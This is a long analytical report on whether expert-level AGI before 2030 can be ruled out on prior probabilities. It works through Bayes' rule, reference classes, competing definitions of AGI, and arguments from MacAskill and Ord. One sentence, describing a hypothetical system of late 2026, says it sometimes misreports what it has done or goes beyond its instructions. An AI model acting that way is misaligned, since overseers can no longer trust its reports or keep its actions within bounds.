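# Can expert-level AGI this decade be ruled out on priors?

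## What does it mean to reject AGI this decade on priors?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI that could do the whole range of intellectual work people do, unlike a chess engine or a translation program, which does one kind of task. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both aim to build it. Definitions differ, and the choice of definition can change a forecast by decades. This report uses a strict one, in which expert-level AGI is an AI at least as good as the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task. The wording follows *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose best-known member is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher.

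Forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ widely. Bouchard (2025), in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, put the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at significantly less than 1 in 1,000. Kokotajlo's published distribution, which the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) discusses in *Broad timelines*, gives 28% to the US presidential term ending in January 2029 and 35% to the next, or 63% in total by January 2033. The end dates are about three weeks apart, so the numbers are nearly comparable, although Bouchard's definition of general intelligence includes fast learning from little data and Kokotajlo's does not mention it. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a 2025 review of five groups of experts by 80,000 Hours, found that AGI before 2030 was within the range of expert opinion and judged none of the forecasts reliable enough to rule it in or out.

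Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. Kokotajlo's are about 1.7 to 1 and Bouchard's are below 1 to 999, so they differ by a factor of at least 1,700. Some of that gap comes from how they interpret the same AI systems, and some of it predates those systems. In 2018, four years before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo already put the chance of machines matching human intelligence by 2040 at 30%, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). To reach the same forecast, someone who starts there needs much weaker evidence than someone who starts at 1 in 10,000.

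Other people reject AGI this decade on priors, which means they think it is so improbable to begin with that nobody needs to examine the evidence closely. Whether this reasoning can work depends on some simple arithmetic.

### Bayes' rule

A prior is the probability a person gives to a claim before taking a stated body of evidence into account. The posterior is the probability after taking it into account. Bayes' rule connects the two, and its odds form is the easiest to use:

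posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose an airline loses one suitcase in a hundred. A traveller waiting at the carousel should start with odds of 1 to 99 that hers is lost, and raise them as other bags come out and hers doesn't. Once three quarters of the bags are out, the chance that she still hasn't seen hers is 100% if it is lost and 25% if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is therefore 4, which makes the odds 4 to 99 and the probability that her bag is lost about 4%. Once 95% of the bags are out, the ratio is 20 and the probability is about 17%. At 99%, the probability is about 50%.

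### Reference classes, and what a prior leaves out

The airline's past bags are a reference class, a set of past cases used to estimate how likely an outcome is in a new one. Forecasting from such a set is called the outside view. The inside view is forecasting from the details of the new case, as the traveller does when she remembers that her first flight landed late and the baggage crew had 35 minutes to get her suitcase across the airport.

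The same detail can go into either view. If the airline loses one bag in ten on connections that short, she can take short connections as her reference class and start at odds of 1 to 9, which brings her to 69% when 95% of the bags are out. Or she can start from all bags and treat the short connection as evidence, which should give her the same probability. Doing both would count the connection twice. A prior therefore depends on what evidence is left out of it, and two people can state different priors merely because they disagree about what to count as background and what to count as evidence.

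People choose priors about advanced AI in different ways. In the comments on *The basic argument for AI safety*, a forum essay about superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability, so a stronger claim than AGI), one commenter takes all possible decades as the reference class and concludes that the chance for any single decade is "way less than 1%". A reply proposes narrowing the class to decades that already feature surprising progress in AI and a fair number of experts who take the prospect seriously. Another commenter gives superintelligence a 25% chance over the next hundred years, spreads that evenly to get 2.5% per decade, and divides by five to be careful, which gives 0.5%. Each of these can reasonably be called a prior, but anyone who adopts the narrower class has already counted recent progress and cannot count it again as evidence.

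A reference class can also rest on an inside view. In *Even after GPT-4, AI researchers forecasted a 50% chance of…*, Bouchard argues that AGI needs progress in fundamental science, and that no science Bouchard knows of has gone from its unsettled early stage to mastered technology in seven years. That historical pattern may well be right, but it applies to AGI only if the missing piece is new fundamental science, which is a judgement about today's AI systems. The sceptic in the comments below the forum essay uses a different precedent, Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine. Ada Lovelace warned in 1843 against exaggerated ideas of its powers, and a century passed before ENIAC, the first general-purpose digital computer. The reply there is that rapid progress was still more likely in her period than in an arbitrary one, even if the odds were 99 to 1 that progress would soon stall.

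### Low priors, low forecasts and dismissals

"AGI by 2030 is very unlikely" can express three different positions, and people often argue against one of them when they have met another.

A person may have a low prior and let evidence raise it. Eli Lifland, a colleague of Kokotajlo's, is a well-documented example. In 2021 he gave a little over 10% to transformative AI, a related milestone, by 2036, applying a rule of thumb that people interested in AI safety lean towards early dates. By July 2022 AI systems had done much better than he expected on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects. He moved to about 20%, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 2. His median date for AGI, the date by which he thinks it as likely as not to have arrived, went from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025, and then back out to January 2035 as he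 corrected his models. Ordinary evidence doesn't account for every shift, since Lifland attributes one in 2024 partly to spending time around people with shorter timelines.

Others may reach a low forecast by weighing the evidence, as Bouchard mostly does. AlphaStar, a DeepMind program for the strategy game StarCraft II, needed 60,000 years of simulated play to reach the top league, while a human professional needs 23 years on a deliberately generous count. Bouchard argues that more computing cannot close a gap that large, that many skills, such as psychotherapy, have almost no training data, and that language models had not produced one correct and novel idea in any scientific field. Events since November 2025 have made the last premise out of date. A reader who finds a false premise in a forecast like this has a reason to revise the forecast.

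A dismissal on priors makes the stronger claim that the starting probability is too low for any available evidence to raise it enough to matter. This is true in some cases. If the airline lost one bag in ten million, the traveller could watch 99% of the bags go by without hers and the chance of loss would still be about 1 in 100,000, so she could reasonably ignore the belt until it stopped.

How low is too low depends on how strong the evidence could be. The likelihood ratios needed to lift various priors follow directly from Bayes' rule:

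| Prior | Ratio needed to reach 10% | Ratio needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 4.3 | 39 |
| 1% | 11 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 111 | 999 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 11,000 | about 100,000 |

So a dismissal needs both a prior and a ceiling on the likelihood ratio, and the commenter who wrote "way less than 1%" offered only the prior. For a sense of scale, Ryan Greenblatt reports in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) that a few months of results in software engineering (SWE) raised his probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to perhaps 26%. That milestone is not AGI, but the implied likelihood ratio is again about 2. Seven independent updates of that size would multiply the odds by 128, enough to raise a prior of 1 in 1,000 above 10%. A prior of 1 in 100,000 would need fourteen to pass 10%. Successive AI models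 are far from independent evidence, since they come from the same few laboratories and continue the same trends, so their combined effect would be smaller. Still, a prior of 1 in 1,000 is not obviously too low for such evidence to overcome.

The pure form of the dismissal is also hard to maintain in argument. When pressed, the commenter replied that it "all comes down to" whether current technology is relevant to superintelligence, and that it is not. That may be correct, but it is a claim about evidence. Another participant pointed out that informed people disagree on this hard question, so one should leave some room for being wrong. Even a little room matters, because someone who gives a 10% chance that current methods are relevant, and a 20% chance of success within the decade if they are, already gives a 2% chance of success.

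People can share a prior and still disagree about the likelihood ratio. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that a person may expect benchmark scores to climb quickly but human-level AI to arrive late, because they think benchmarks are a poor proxy for it. Much of the disagreement between Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who has argued for multi-decade timelines, is of this kind, and neither dismisses the evidence.

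Most arguments in the wider dispute bear on only one position. Whether AGI is an extraordinary claim that demands extraordinary evidence bears on dismissal, because it concerns how low a prior can reasonably go. The decades of research that have not produced AGI help set an ordinary prior, as does the growth in computing and in the number of researchers. The argument that AGI needs many separate advances lowers the prior if it rests on how technologies develop in general, and lowers the forecast if it rests on gaps in present systems. Failed predictions and slow economic change can serve as a reference class or as evidence, but not both. The abilities of current systems, and the expectations of forecasters who have studied them, bear on the posterior. A demonstration that today's AI is bad at something therefore supports a low forecast but not a dismissal, which has to hold whatever the evidence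 turns out to be.

### The end date and the threshold

"This decade" here runs to the end of 2030. A fixed date helps because the window in "within ten years" moves forward every time someone repeats the phrase. The choice of date also makes a large difference to the probability. Kokotajlo's distribution gives 28% by January 2029, about 50% by the end of 2030 and 63% by January 2033, and a careless reader could report any of these as his probability for "around 2030". Ord's distribution is for AI that is powerful enough to take over the world if misaligned and is already doubling the pace of science and technology. It gives about a 1 in 5 chance of such AI in the next five years and has its median in 2038.

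A forecast can put the probability of AGI above a given threshold by 2036 but below it by 2030. For example, a 10% chance spread evenly over the fifteen years from 2021 gives about 7% for the first ten. The even spread is a simplification, because people disagree about whether the chance is concentrated in the present years. The date of the estimate also matters. In December 2026 only four years of the decade remain, and a 25% chance per century, spread evenly, comes to 1% over four years.

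Forecasts may also be conditional. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), AI Futures Project says its estimates now assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. The chance that AGI actually arrives by a given date must be somewhat lower. Forecasts also vary with the definition used, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND. In one large survey they cite, AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Matching the dates and definitions removes some of the disagreement, but according to the RAND study, much remains even among people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data.

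"Substantial probability" here means roughly 10% or more, a threshold chosen for practical reasons. Governments prepare for grave events they think unlikely, such as a conflict over Taiwan or an attack like September 11, to use Sarma and colleagues' examples. A threshold near 50% would therefore be far too high for an event this serious. *The basic argument for AI safety* treats 1% as a credible risk, which is defensible for deciding whether to pay attention. But spreading the 25% evenly over a century already gives 1% for the next four years, without using any fact about current AI, so 1% is too low to count as "substantial". The 2021 estimate that Lifland shared, "more than a 10% chance" by 2036, also used 10%. Someone who puts the probability at 10% can still truthfully call AGI this decade unlikely, since the odds are nine to one against it.

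## What counts as matching the best human experts?

Two people can agree on everything an AI system has done and still disagree about whether it is AGI. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) examined the common claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. He judged the claim by several kinds of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. Definitions based on task performance could support it, but those based on a full profile of mental abilities, or on how efficiently a system learns new skills, could not. Economic definitions gave no answer without evidence that AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, so a second judge might disagree about particular cases.

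Even a plain phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or how much time and help each side gets. A forecaster also needs to know whether the AI may cost more than a person, whether one system has to do everything, and whether the AI must be doing the work or only be able to do it.

### The main definitions

The AI Futures Project calls a system that meets the strict definition a "top-expert-dominating AI" and sets no limit on its cost. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, sets nearly the same standard for ability but requires the AI to cost no more than a human doing the same work. It defines AGI as AI that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, whether it is a single program or a collection of narrower ones that together cover those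 tasks.

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind, in *Position*, define five levels of AGI rather than a single threshold. An "Emerging" AGI is equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better, a "Competent" one reaches the median of skilled adults, an "Expert" one the 90th percentile and a "Virtuoso" the 99th, while a superhuman system outperforms everyone. They compare the AI only with people who have the skill in question, so they would judge its English prose against that of fluent, literate adults. They think the Competent level best fits most older definitions. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's safety plans, consider AI at the 99th percentile and rename that level "Exceptional". Even this level is some way short of the best human experts, since a profession of a million people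 has ten thousand in its top 1%.

OpenAI's 2018 charter uses the term AGI for "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues place this definition at their Virtuoso level. They object that some kinds of intelligence have no clear market value, and that an AI's economic value appears only once people deploy it, which they may decline to do for legal or social reasons. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a newer statement by OpenAI's chief executive, keeps AGI in the company's mission but does not define it.

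Some definitions of AGI rest entirely on economic effects. METR, a group that tests AI systems, lists two in its overview *AGI*. One is $100 billion in profits, which the press attributed to Microsoft and OpenAI. The other is world economic growth of 10%, which comes from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Both effects could lag years behind the ability, so they are poor measures of when it arrives. METR's own definition requires an AI to take over nearly all non-physical work and do it as well as experts would, even on complicated projects lasting months.

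*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a lower human standard, a well-educated adult, but tests it more systematically. It adapts human tests for ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the model behind most modern intelligence tests. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score, and a system that scores 100% is an AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. The mathematics part stops at calculus, so proving new theorems would not raise a system's score.

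A survey question in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) has the most exact wording. The AI must be on sale and must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the occupation's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. The institute uses professionals' 2025 performance, so the standard doesn't rise as people start to work with better AI. But a footnote in the same publication describes the milestone as beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a different standard.

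The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He treats adoption separately, and sees an even chance that AI will go from being able to do 90% of these jobs to actually doing half of them in less than ten years.

Alexander's 90% is the share of jobs an AI can do completely, while the survey's is the share of tasks it can do within each job. An AI that does nine tenths of the tasks in every office job could meet the survey's standard but not Alexander's, because it may be unable to do any of those jobs alone. An AI that does nine out of ten jobs completely, and the tenth not at all, would meet only Alexander's standard.

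| Definition | Which tasks | Which humans | Cost | One system or many | Ability or use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Top experts | No limit given | One | Ability |
| Davidson | Virtually any cognitive task | Any human | No more than a human | Either | Ability |
| Morris and colleagues, Competent level | Most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills | Median of skilled adults | No limit given | One | Ability |
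| Shah and colleagues, Exceptional level | A wide range of non-physical tasks | 99th percentile of skilled adults | No limit given | One | Ability |
| OpenAI | Most economically valuable work | "Humans" | No limit given | "Systems", so perhaps many | Unclear |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten broad mental abilities | One well-educated adult | No limit given | One | Ability |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 90% of useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | 90th-percentile professional of 2025 | Up to 5 times a human | One | Ability, in a product on sale |
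| Astral Codex Ten | 90% of knowledge-work jobs | People who do those jobs | No limit given | Unclear | Ability |

### Experts with a time limit

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed in 2023 to replace the single threshold with a scale based on time. A "t-AGI" outperforms the majority of experts at the majority of cognitive tasks when each expert gets time t per task. A one-second AGI beats them at recognising objects or telling whether a sentence is grammatical. A one-hour AGI beats them at exam papers, short articles and most of the tasks in office jobs, such as diagnosing a patient. A one-day AGI would also have to beat them at negotiating business deals and running scientific experiments, and a one-month AGI at supervising large projects and becoming proficient in new fields. Ngo thinks a one-year AGI would beat them at nearly everything, because people can almost always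 split longer projects into parts.

Adding a second number extends the scale from individuals to groups. A (t, n)-AGI beats any group of n people working together for time t. When Ngo thinks of superintelligence, he usually has in mind a system that beats eight billion people working together for one year.

Ngo chose time as his measure because people find it hard to stay on track over a long task, and he expected language models to find it harder still, since they move further from anything in their training as a task goes on. Training on long tasks also takes more computing and more calendar time. His scale lets people who disagree about whether a system is AGI discuss how far along it is. It also covers learning without a separate requirement, because becoming proficient in a new field is itself a month-long task. His standard is lower than the strict definition because it includes only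 most tasks and most experts, though he doubts that the exact choice of expert matters much.

The scale is less helpful when an AI's success depends on something other than how long a task takes. METR measures an AI system's "time horizon", the human working time needed for software tasks that the system completes at a given success rate. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes at 80% success in May 2026. Redwood Research then forecast that, on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, AIs would have horizons of years to decades at 50% success by the end of the year, but probably only hours or days at 90%. The same system could therefore be a one-year AGI or a one-day AGI at this kind of work, depending on how often it has to succeed. Ngo's definition also covers most cognitive tasks,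 so a time horizon for software alone cannot determine t.

### What the strict definition leaves open

A reader of the AI Futures Project's April 2026 update objected that its definition is useless until somebody specifies what "virtually" means. The reader compared it to predicting when spaceships will go "almost" as fast as light, where 99% is much harder than 98%. Reaching 99% of light speed takes about 50% more energy than reaching 98%, and 99.9% takes more than five times as much as 98%. Whether AI progress follows a similar curve depends on which tasks are left. AI could master the last few per cent quickly if they are tasks nobody has trained it to do, but they could take longer than everything before them if they need years of accumulated judgement.

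Morris and colleagues hesitate to specify the required share of tasks. They expect it to be very high but probably not 100%, since people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. Counting tasks is also somewhat arbitrary, because "run a clinical trial" can be one task or several hundred. For a forecast, it seems reasonable to read "virtually all" as meaning that the exceptions are too minor for anyone to employ a human expert to handle them.

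"The best human experts" could mean one outstanding person or the best people in each field. Hendrycks and colleagues choose a single person and explicitly exclude the combined knowledge and skills of all educated people. The AI Futures wording only makes sense field by field, because no one is a top expert at virtually everything. An AI that met it would match leading oncologists on treatment and leading tax lawyers on tax, so it would already have a wider range of expertise than any person.

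Anthropic has used a standard that is higher in some ways. The company wrote in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" to match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described millions of copies working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* turns this into checkable conditions. The AI must be able to run AI research with virtually no human help, do nearly all the remote research work at most companies in the relevant fields, taking one company at a time, and do the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs. Companies are taken one at a time because an AI may be able to do every job long before there are enough chips for it to do them all at once. The strict definition likewise concerns what the AI can do, not how many copies anyone can afford to run.

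People also disagree about whether an AGI has to learn on the job. Morris and colleagues require the ability to learn new skills, on the grounds that nobody can prepare a system for every use in advance. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, goes furthest and defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring skills, a definition under which performance alone proves little. The strict definition doesn't mention learning but indirectly requires it. A top engineer's work in her third year on a project depends on what she learned in the first two, and an AI that remembers nothing from previous days cannot match it unless something else compensates. Detailed notes might be enough, but one of Alexander's reasons for later dates is that "hackish scratchpads" might not be. If the AI's work in the third year is as good as hers, how it does it should not matter.

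Nearly all these definitions leave out physical work. Morris and colleagues do so partly because robots lag behind software. They say that physical skill makes a system more general but isn't required for AGI, though an AI may need a body to learn some things about the world. Hendrycks and colleagues want to measure the mind and not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". One of their co-authors, Gary Marcus, a sceptic about current AI, had earlier proposed cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen as one of five tests. OpenAI's "economically valuable work" would include plumbing if taken literally, though Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant this, since it closed its robotics division in 2021. Leaving out physical work makes AGI easier to reach, and it means that expert-level AGI could arrive while most nurses and builders still had their jobs.

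### Uneven ability

The harder problem is that AI systems are good and bad at different things from people. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information. No educated adult has a profile like that. We can safely assume that a person who can do university mathematics will remember tomorrow what her manager told her today, but we can't assume the same of an AI.

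An average hides such gaps. With ten equal parts, a system with no lasting memory can still score 90%.

 

In people, as *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) points out, an extreme weakness in one core ability usually impairs a person's functioning as a whole, so a measure of general intelligence should reward adequacy everywhere. One way to do this is to replace the ordinary average of the ten scores x₁ to x₁₀ with a generalised mean:

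score = ((x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + x₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average, and as p falls, weak abilities count for more. A system that scores 100% on nine abilities and 10% on memory gets 91% when p is 1, 79% as p approaches 0, and 53% when p is −1. If it scored zero on memory instead, its total would be zero for any p at or below 0. Whether such a system counts as close to AGI therefore depends on the choice of p.

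A low p fits the strict definition better, because "virtually all" concerns a system's weakest abilities, not its average. Morris and colleagues similarly argue that finding tasks that people can typically do and a system can't is enough to show that the system is not an AGI at some level. But not every silly mistake should count. A system may be an excellent lawyer even if it miscounts the chairs in a photograph, but not if it forgets a client's instructions.

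According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object that Morris and colleagues treat a system as either narrow or general. They instead propose five levels of generality, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied those tasks are. These levels better describe an uneven system, but a forecaster still has to choose a level.

### Judging a system of late 2026

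Suppose a system has roughly the strengths and weaknesses of the leading models at the end of 2026. It solves research problems in mathematics that specialists could not. It often completes software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and does best where results are easy to check. It writes competently about nearly any subject and costs less than a professional for most tasks. It is unreliable over weeks of work, and it sometimes misreports what it has done or goes beyond its instructions. It keeps notes from one job to the next but does not learn a role as a new employee does.

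The verdicts below are judgements because Hendrycks and colleagues published no scores for models after GPT-5, and most of the other definitions have no agreed test.

| Definition | Verdict | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, Emerging level | Meets | It is better than an unskilled person at most cognitive tasks |
| Morris and colleagues, Competent level | Nearly meets | It probably reaches the median on most tasks, but its ability to learn new skills is in doubt |
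| Hendrycks and colleagues | Nearly meets | It can score at most 90% without lasting memory |
| Ngo's scale | Meets one hour, nearly meets one day, fails one month | It makes discoveries but cannot be trusted to supervise a large project |
| Astral Codex Ten | Fails | It does much of most office jobs but few of them from start to finish |
| OpenAI | Fails | It needs too much supervision, and it does no physical work if that counts |
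| Forecasting Research Institute | Fails | A single occupation in which it falls short is enough |
| Shah and colleagues, Exceptional level | Fails | It reaches the 99th percentile in some fields but not across a wide range |
| Davidson | Fails | It falls short on long tasks, although the price is acceptable |
| AI Futures Project | Fails | It matches top experts in a few fields, not in virtually all |

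Someone who says AGI is already here and someone who says it isn't could both describe this system accurately. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the language models of that year were already AGI because they could discuss and attempt so many kinds of things. By that standard, this system easily qualifies, and the probability of AGI this decade is 100%.

Most of the failures occur because the system cannot work alone on a long job and get better at it. If a developer fixed that, the system might meet several of these definitions within a short time. If the problem is hard to fix, the system could continue to fail all of them, however many theorems it proves.

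### What a higher bar does to the prior

If every system that meets one definition of expert-level AGI also meets a second, the first is no more likely to be met this decade than the second. A stricter definition therefore lowers any prior, and it is useful to know by how much.

Methods that rely on broad reference classes give almost no guidance on what counts as matching the best human experts. Davidson starts with the probability, as judged before AI research began, that its first year would produce AGI. He chooses a value by considering classes such as ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. AI at the 90th percentile of professionals and AI at the 99th both belong to that class. His preferred range, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, is more than wide enough to cover the difference between them. Davidson himself asks whether his framework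 is sensitive enough to the choice of milestone.

This is awkward for both sides. Nobody can get a tiny prior out of such a method merely by insisting on a strict definition. Equally, nobody should take a prior for "AGI" in some loose sense and apply it unchanged to AI that matches the best experts. The discount has to come from a separate estimate:

P(strict AGI by 2030) = P(looser AGI by 2030) × P(strict AGI by 2030, given looser AGI by 2030)

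The last term depends mainly on how long AI takes to get from ordinary professional ability to the top. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gives a 25% chance of his 90%-of-jobs AGI by 2027 and 50% by 2034, which implies about 36% by the end of 2030 if the probability rises linearly. He then estimates how much longer it will take until AI is obviously smarter than the top geniuses in 90% of fields, with a different AI for each field if necessary. He gives a 25% chance that this takes less than a year, 50% less than four years and 75% less than ten. If the length of this gap does not depend on when it begins, his estimates imply roughly a 15% chance of genius-level AI by the end of 2030. On these figures, the much stricter definition cuts the probability by somewhat more than half. A sceptic who wants the definition alone to cut it a hundredfold, from 10% to 1 in 1,000, must be almost certain that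 the gap will outlast the decade.

Alexander expects a short gap because AI went from worse than a child to expert level within a few years in many fields, and the distance from expert to genius is smaller. He notes that in chess and Go, AI went from first beating professionals to beating everyone in only a few years. He also gives reasons for doubt. Training data is plentiful within the human range but scarce above it, and a shortage of computing power could slow progress there too. A system may also beat experts in a contest because it is vastly better at some things while still foolish at others, whereas real mastery takes many skills.

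Chess and Go are also unusually favourable cases. Every game has a clear winner, so a program can improve by playing against itself without any human examples. Proof checkers give AI systems similarly clear feedback in mathematics. Nothing comparable exists for running a company or treating a patient with several illnesses, where results arrive late and people dispute what caused them. The gap may well be short in mathematics and programming and long in medicine or management, and AI can't match the best experts at virtually everything until it matches them in the slowest of these fields.

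## Is AGI this decade too extraordinary a claim to take seriously?

Ruling out AGI this decade on priors requires a very low starting probability, and several people have tried to argue for one without using any facts about AI. They point to the number of decades in which AGI might arrive, to how unlikely anyone is to live at a turning point in history, or to the rule that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence.

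### One decade among many

The commenter who put the chance for any single decade at "way less than 1%" was answering the philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell, whose forum essay argued that nobody can be confident superintelligence is more than ten years away. Applied to AGI, the commenter's argument is:

1. AGI could arrive in any of a very large number of decades.
2. Before anyone looks at evidence, no decade is more likely than another.
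3. So the probability for this decade is far below 1%.
4. The evidence that AGI is near is too weak to raise so low a probability by much.

The result depends on the number of decades, which the commenter did not give. If AGI is certain to arrive eventually, an even spread gives less than 1% per decade only if it covers more than 1,000 years. To get 0.1%, it must cover 10,000 years. The probability can't be spread evenly over an endless future, because any equal chance above zero would add up to more than 100%, and a chance of zero in every decade would add up to zero. An even spread therefore needs an end date, and the choice of that date alone determines the chance per decade.

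The choice also implies bold forecasts that need reasons. A person who spreads the probability evenly over 10,000 years is 99% sure that AGI is more than a century away and 90% sure that it is more than a millennium away.

Someone who really doesn't know whether AGI takes decades or millennia of work could instead give each order of magnitude the same probability, counting from the start of research. The usual starting point is the Dartmouth workshop of 1956. The period from 10 to 100 years after it then gets the same share as the period from 100 to 1,000 years. If AGI has not arrived after t₁ years, and the cut-off is T years, the chance that it arrives by year t₂ is:

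log(t₂/t₁) / log(T/t₁)

For the ten years from 2021 to 2030, t₁ is about 65 and t₂ about 75.

| Cut-off, counted from 1956 | Even spread over the remaining years | Equal chance per order of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| 10,000 years | 0.1% | 2.8% |
| 1 million years | 0.001% | 1.5% |

The figures in both columns assume that AGI arrives before the cut-off, so anyone who doubts this should lower them. Moving the cut-off from a thousand years to a million divides the even-spread figure by about 1,000 but the other figure by only 3.5. The second method therefore depends much less on the cut-off, which nobody knows.

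Using a prior with no built-in timescale is still a choice. The physicist Carlton Caves warned in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000) that such a prior suits some cases and not others. It would be wrong for a human life, because we know roughly how long people live. It is more defensible for AGI because we don't know how long AGI takes to invent, but anyone with good grounds for a particular timescale should use that instead.

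The commenter argued for expecting a long wait by comparing science to a ladder that may be endless, where having climbed many steps doesn't mean that few are left. Yetter-Chappell replied by imagining someone at the end of history listing the 100 greatest periods of breakthroughs in computer science before superintelligence. Yetter-Chappell would find it incredible to deny that the present is on the list. If superintelligence comes from one of those periods and each is equally likely, ours has a 1% chance. The ladder comparison is a fair warning against reading too much into recent progress, but it gives no reason to think that thousands of steps remain. On the other side, a participant who thought the chance was above 1% admitted having no real evidence that AGI is fewer than 20 comparable jumps away.

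### Living at a special time

A more ambitious argument starts from the importance of AGI:

1. If AGI arrives this decade, we are probably living at the most influential time in history.
2. History may last for a million centuries or more, and only one of them can be the most influential, so it is extremely unlikely to be ours.
3. The evidence that ours is the one is not strong enough to overcome this.
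4. So AGI will almost certainly not arrive this decade.

The philosopher William MacAskill defended the second and third steps in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019). He applied them to a scenario in which AGI quickly becomes superintelligent and its goals, or those of the people who control it, determine the whole future. He defined the most influential time as the one when an altruist who cares about the distant future could do the most good with a given amount of resources.

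His starting figures are deliberately rough. The last stars will form naturally in about a trillion years. If civilisation has a 0.01% chance of surviving until then, we should expect at least a million more centuries, which gives our century a prior of 1 in a million. Counting only the first tenth of that time raises the prior to 1 in 100,000.

Raising the probability that this is the most influential time ever from 1 in 100,000 to 10% takes a likelihood ratio of about 10,000. A clinical trial that just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance provides a ratio of about 3. MacAskill also points out that people in many earlier periods, such as the Reformation and the world wars, could have thought they had good evidence of living at the decisive moment. If one unexceptional century in a hundred offers evidence that looks this good, the likelihood ratio is at most 100, which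 raises the probability to only 1 in 1,000. He argues that someone who concludes that this is the most influential time ever should suspect a mistake in the reasoning, just as someone who deals a pack of cards in perfect order should suspect that nobody shuffled it. After allowing for ways the present does look unusual, such as its fast economic growth, MacAskill settled on a probability of 0.1% to 1%.

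Toby Ord agreed in the comments that the evidence probably couldn't clear such a high bar, but he rejected the evenly spread prior that set the bar so high. He argued that a prior should decline over a range that has a beginning but no natural end, especially for an event that can happen only once. If humanity dies out or permanently locks in its values in one century, it can't do so in a later one, so the early centuries should get more of the probability.

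Ord illustrated this with Laplace's rule, a formula for the chance of a first success after a run of failures. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries without such an event, so the chance of one in the next century is about 1 in 2,000. Ord prefers to count lives instead of years, since more people means more opportunities. About a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, which gives a chance of about 5%. He prefers a variant of the rule that halves both figures. All of these estimates use the same idea as the right-hand column above, an equal chance for each order of magnitude.

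Ord argued that MacAskill's conclusion depends almost entirely on a choice that a reasonable person could make differently, though he did not insist that his own prior was correct. Even a little doubt about MacAskill's choice has a large effect. Someone who gives 10% weight to Ord's prior of 5% and 90% to MacAskill's 1 in 100,000 starts at about 0.5%.

MacAskill objected that, by Ord's method, the first human should have assigned a 50% chance to being the strongest person ever, even knowing that billions would follow. He also objected that the result depends on the starting point, which could be the origin of our species, the first farms or the first computers. Ord replied that he would not use the method for qualities like strength when the population size is known, but would use it where an early occurrence rules out later ones.

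Another participant distinguished the first time something happens from the time it happens most. The first year in which somebody is named Steve probably comes early in history, while the year with the most Steves could come at any time. MacAskill was asking about the most influential century, but the arrival of AGI is a first. A reader can therefore agree with him and still have no reason to spread the probability of AGI's arrival evenly over a million centuries. His objection about the starting point does apply to AGI, although 1956 is easier to defend than the origin of our species, when nobody could have built a computer.

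The argument's first step is also weaker than it looks, because AGI could arrive in one century and a later century could still be more influential. The laws of probability give a limit:

P(AGI this century) ≤ P(this century is the most influential) / P(this century is the most influential, given AGI)

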